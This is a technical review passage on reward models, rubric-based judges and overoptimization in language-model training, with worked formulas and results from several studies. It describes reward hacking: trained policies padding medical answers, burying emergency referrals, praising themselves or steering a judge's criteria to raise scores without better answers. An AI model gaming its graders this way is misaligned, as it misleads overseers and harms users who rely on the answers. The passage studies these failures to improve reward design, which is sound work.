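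The second and last rows are relevant to whether judging is easier than producing. The policy improved when a 72-billion-parameter model graded its answers with a checklist, but mostly got worse when it was trained to copy the same model's answers. The methods differ in other ways too, since copying trains the policy on text it would not have written itself. Judging was also not enough without the checklist. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a judge loses much of its advantage over the writer when it also has to decide which qualities matter.

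Some of the improvement may come from information that the request didn't contain. When the 72-billion-parameter model wrote checklists from the request alone, the trained policy scored 76.9 on IFEval and 72.8 on FollowBench, down from 78.6 and 75.3. On InFoBench, the two kinds of checklist worked equally well. A developer could also put the checklist in the policy's prompt, but Viswanathan and colleagues don't report testing this. Such a test would show how much of the gain a better prompt could produce without training.

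Grading the answers took about four days on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, while training the policy took three hours. The judge was also ten times the policy's size, so the results don't show that a model can improve itself by checking its own work. In the published version, the team reports that the same data also improved Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, although neither model had written the answers, so developers may be able to grade answers once and use the scores to train several policies.

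A direct test would compare four ways of applying one rule to one policy: putting the rule in the prompt, having a judge pick the best of several prompted answers, training the policy to imitate prompted answers, and training it with reinforcement learning on the judge's scores. Until someone runs this test, starting with the prompt is the sensible default. Training on scores looks worthwhile when the prompted policy follows the rule only some of the time and a judge can reliably identify when it does, or when the policy has to follow the rule even when users try to make it break it.

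### Current practice at developers

OpenAI has continued to use written policies in its rewards. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), it trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B by deliberative alignment, including the stage in which a judge supplies safety rewards. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI kept both stages but changed the reward. Earlier training rewarded correct refusals, while the newer reward penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and otherwise favours the most helpful answer the policy allows.

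*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that DeepSeek trained a safety reward model for R1 on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe. If a written policy guided the labeling, it would have influenced R1 only through the labels, as in Constitutional AI.

Outside safety, programs supply much of the reward for mathematics and code by comparing answers with known solutions or running tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists rubrics, learned reward models and language-model judges as the options for tasks without exact answers, such as creative writing. Written rules are thus an established part of the reward for safety at one leading developer and a recognised option elsewhere, but it is much less clear how much of the total reward they determine in any large training run.

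## What training pressure does to scoring errors

A chatbot that misreads one request in a hundred gives about one bad reply in a hundred. The same error rate in a reward model can do far more damage, because training reinforces the highest-scoring answers, including some that score high by mistake. The policy therefore learns to write more of the answers that the reward model overrates.

### How a rare error becomes common

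Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a policy's answers correctly and wrongly places the other 1% above all the rest. An ordinary accuracy test on random pairs would barely show the problem. About 2% of pairs contain exactly one overrated answer, and in roughly half of those the overrated answer is in fact the better one, so the reward model gets about 99% of the pairs right.

Suppose a developer generates N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. That answer is correctly scored only if all N are, which has a probability of 0.99^N. The developer therefore keeps an overrated answer with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 8% for 8 answers, 47% for 64, and 92% for 256.

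The calculation assumes that every answer has the same independent 1% chance of being overrated, but real errors probably cluster on certain questions. If they occurred on only one question in ten, and affected 10% of the answers there, picking the best of 64 would almost always select an overrated answer on those questions and never on the others. It would then select an overrated answer on about 10% of all questions.

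Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original policy, which gives the quantity r − β · KL. The policy that maximises it has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀(y | x) is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), up to a shared constant. If the reward model overrates 1% of answers by 1 point and β is 0.2, their probability grows by a factor of e^5, or about 148, relative to the others. The odds of an overrated answer go from 1 to 99 to 148 to 99, which is a share of about 60%. The average score rises by 0.59, and the answers are no better than before.

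This assumes that the overrated answers are otherwise as good as the rest, and that training reaches the optimum. If they were half a point worse, their net lead would be 0.5 and their share would reach only 11%. In practice, training also stops short of the optimum, and a policy has to produce an overrated answer before training can reinforce it. But with eight attempts per question, an error that affects 1% of answers appears on about 8% of questions, so a run with thousands of questions will contain hundreds of examples.

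A larger β keeps the error rare. The overrated share is 7% at β = 0.5 and over 99% at β = 0.1. However, deserved and mistaken points have the same effect in the formula, so a penalty that suppresses the error also suppresses real improvements of the same size.

### Measuring overoptimization

Researchers call it overoptimization when further training against a reward model stops improving the answers or makes them worse. Measuring it requires a second standard to compare the reward model's scores with. Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern in 2022 by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They optimized against imperfect "proxy" models and tracked the gold score. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL distance from the original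 policy, then levelled off or fell.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and also tried the exponential reweighting above. With both methods, the peak gold score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 40% when M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. They conclude that a developer should let the policy's drift grow only in proportion to log M.

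It isn't clear how to apply this advice to a rule-conditioned reward model. The model has no training comparisons for an unseen rule. What it learned from other rules must help somewhat, but nobody has measured how much. A safe amount of training under one rule may be too much under another.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of text-generating judges on creative writing. One kind was trained by reinforcement learning and reasoned before choosing between two stories, while the other was trained by supervised fine-tuning and gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on a fixed set of human stories. But when both kinds were used to train policies, the gold judge preferred the policies trained with verdict-only judges in seven of eight settings.

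In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating under the gold judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that gap, the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. By then, a policy trained with the same judge, but without the judge's fine-tuning, had a rating of 542. A judge taken from partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy on the fixed stories, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

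The ranking of the two kinds of judge is uncertain, because the gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories from two settings, it preferred the verdict-only stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The gold judge also read stories one pair at a time, so it couldn't detect repetition across hundreds of them. In one of the verdict-only runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

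These judges applied no developer's rule, but the result still matters for the analogy with instruction-following because most of the evidence that reward models can follow rules comes from their accuracy on fixed answers. If accuracy on fixed stories is a poor guide to which judge trains the best policy, accuracy on fixed answers under a rule may be too.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

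In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, each with its own checklist of written criteria. A judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria that the answer met.

They then used a different judge to measure two things on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria agreed on by physicians and kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table averages three runs of each trained version.

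| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the proposed remedy | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. In a separate set of runs, most of the drop in appropriateness happened in the first 50 of 300 steps. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in text.

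A summed reward credits a criterion at the same rate whether it is easy or hard to meet. To test what this encourages, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore get a higher reward by leaving out the most important recommendation and naming more items.

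ProRubric groups the criteria in each checklist into two to five parts that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A part earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria, and it loses that credit if the answer commits a listed failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose a checklist gives equal weight to the right decision and three easy reminders. An answer with only the reminders scores 75% if the points are added up, but zero if all four criteria belong to one part.

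The remedy recovered a little over a third of the lost appropriateness, which left the policy well below the untrained model on that measure. The researchers point out that the untrained model has its own weakness, since its cautious answers miss most of the coverage criteria. But the reward still adds up the parts, so extra material can raise the score, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

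Some obvious alternatives had less effect. Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, and a KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning much, as the e^(r/β) formula suggests. The result for a single score is more surprising, because Pan and colleagues found that judges are usually more accurate when they check one criterion at a time, but accurate verdicts on each criterion can still add up to a bad reward.

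The judge's own errors also contributed. Before training, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed an answer that the independent judge failed. After training, this happened on nearly half of the criteria, as the policy had moved towards answers that only the first judge accepted.

The effect of training varied by subject. In separate tests on 200 prompts per subject, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained policies without a rubric. In medicine, one preferred the untrained policy in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%, while in writing both almost always preferred the trained policy. Training with rubrics therefore doesn't always make answers worse, but we can't tell whether it has from a rising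 rubric score alone.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already checked rubric-trained policies with a panel of three judges from other model families. They separate two causes of reward hacking: a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes or what the rubric leaves out. The September study adds a third cause, the way the criteria are combined, because changing only that recovered part of the loss.

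The choice of judge can matter about as much as training itself. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. After training, HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. Because the rubrics were the same in every run, the differences in answer length between runs came from what each judge rewarded.

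### Criteria that bend towards the answer

Generative reward models often write their own criteria before scoring an answer. If they read the answer first, it can influence the criteria. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* (ICML 2026) calls this "principle drift" and reports that policies learn to exploit it with showy or evasive answers.

Suppose a reward model scores poems about grief and chooses its criteria after reading each one. It might list rich vocabulary as a criterion for a poem full of rare words and give it 9 out of 10, then list restraint for a plain poem and give that 9 as well. Because the criteria differ, the two scores are a poor guide to which poem is better. A policy can also raise its score by writing something that leads the reward model to choose favourable criteria.

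The paper's remedy, IP-GRM, scores answers in two stages. The reward model first writes criteria P from the question Q alone, then reads the answer R and uses the criteria to produce a judgement J and a score r. The project page, *IP-GRM for Creative Writing*, writes the stages as P(P | Q) and P(J, r | Q, P, R). Nothing the policy writes can change P, and the reward model can write the criteria once and reuse them for every answer to the question. Reusing them matters for GRPO because it compares the scores of those answers, and would treat a score difference caused by different criteria as a difference in quality.

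*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how this order affects Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model. The model scored answers directly, with criteria written after reading each answer, or with shared criteria written from the question alone.

| Benchmark | Answers per question | No stated criteria | Criteria written after reading the answer | Criteria written from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
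| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

Writing the criteria from the question did better on all three benchmarks, by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points. The gain grew with the number of answers, which is expected if separate criteria make scores harder to compare, but three benchmarks that differ in many other ways aren't enough to establish the pattern. The answers were also fixed, and no policy had adapted them to the judge. Principle drift could do more harm once a policy trains against the judge.

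Both methods have a drawback. *Beyond Rubrics* found that criteria written without reading the answers often miss what distinguishes them. Hu and colleagues therefore let their reward model, CE-RM-4B, adjust a score for qualities that its criteria don't cover. This makes the scores more complete, but it again lets the answer influence the standard used to judge it.

A developer who writes the rule avoids the most direct form of the problem, because the rule exists before the policy writes an answer. But if the rule is as vague as "prefer helpful answers", the reward model's standard for helpfulness could still depend on the answer it reads. A developer may do better to have the reward model spell out what the rule means for each question before it reads the answer.

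### Judges age as the answers change

A reward model can become less accurate even if no policy is being trained against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker language models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The main task was difficult mathematics. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the labels didn't depend on taste.

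They trained each of three models in three ways, and all nine resulting judges did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This drop alone doesn't prove that the training data were out of date, because stronger models' mistakes may be harder to find. The better evidence is that judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones at grading newer answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained on newer answers also did fairly well on older ones.

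In reinforcement learning, the newer answers come from the policy, which changes after every update while the reward model usually stays fixed. Singh and colleagues found modest losses, but those answers hadn't been selected for fooling the judge. Their judges also checked for correct solutions, so the study doesn't show whether judges similarly get worse at applying a written rule to newer answers.

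### Adding a rule against an exploit

When a policy exploits an ordinary reward model, developers usually collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers and train again. Sun and colleagues note that Meta did this weekly for LLaMA-2-Chat, over five rounds. A developer with a rule-conditioned reward model can instead add a sentence to the model's input. This advantage of following instructions partly offsets the danger from training pressure.

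While training Dromedary-2 with SALMON, Sun and colleagues noticed three habits that raised the policy's scores without improving its answers. The policy gave general advice when the user needed a concrete solution. It also praised its own answers, which disrupted the reward model's scoring, and it taught too much, for example by adding similar worked examples after solving a mathematics problem. They wrote one rule against each habit and added these rules to the reward model's input, along with three others drawn at random for each prompt. They report that the new rules worked very well, and their test on answer pairs with added self-praise supports that claim for the self-praise rule.

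Reinforcement learning also improved the policy. Its score on MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4, rose from 6.91 to 7.37, compared with 6.88 for LLaMA-2-Chat. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 89% to 98%, and the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 75% to 84%. The reinforcement learning stage also included bonuses for longer answers and for other languages, so these gains don't show how much the three added rules contributed. Dromedary-2 still sometimes invented facts and made reasoning errors.

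Someone has to notice a habit before writing a rule against it, and Sun and colleagues found theirs by reading the policy's answers. Self-praise is easy to spot, but a long medical answer that mentions everything relevant looks thorough. In the September study, the usual rubric score went up while the answers got worse, and the researchers discovered this only by using separate physicians' criteria. Some exploits, such as starting every story with the same line, are also hard to express as a rule for scoring single answers.

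Removing one error may also do little if others remain. Suppose the 1% of overrated answers came from ten different errors, each affecting 0.1% of answers. With 64 answers to choose from, a rule that completely fixed one error would lower the chance of picking an overrated answer only from 47% to 44%. Fixing six would lower it to 23%. The policy would meanwhile learn to produce the remaining errors. A developer would have to keep reading answers and adding rules throughout training, and long lists of rules are harder for a model to apply.

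Other methods can help before anyone has identified the exploit. Liu and colleagues used two judges and excluded from training the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most. The policy scored 0.347 on HealthBench, compared with 0.307 when they simply averaged the two judges' scores and 0.339 with the best single judge. Disagreement can show that at least one score is wrong even if nobody knows why. But if both judges overrate the same answer, it stays in training with a high reward.
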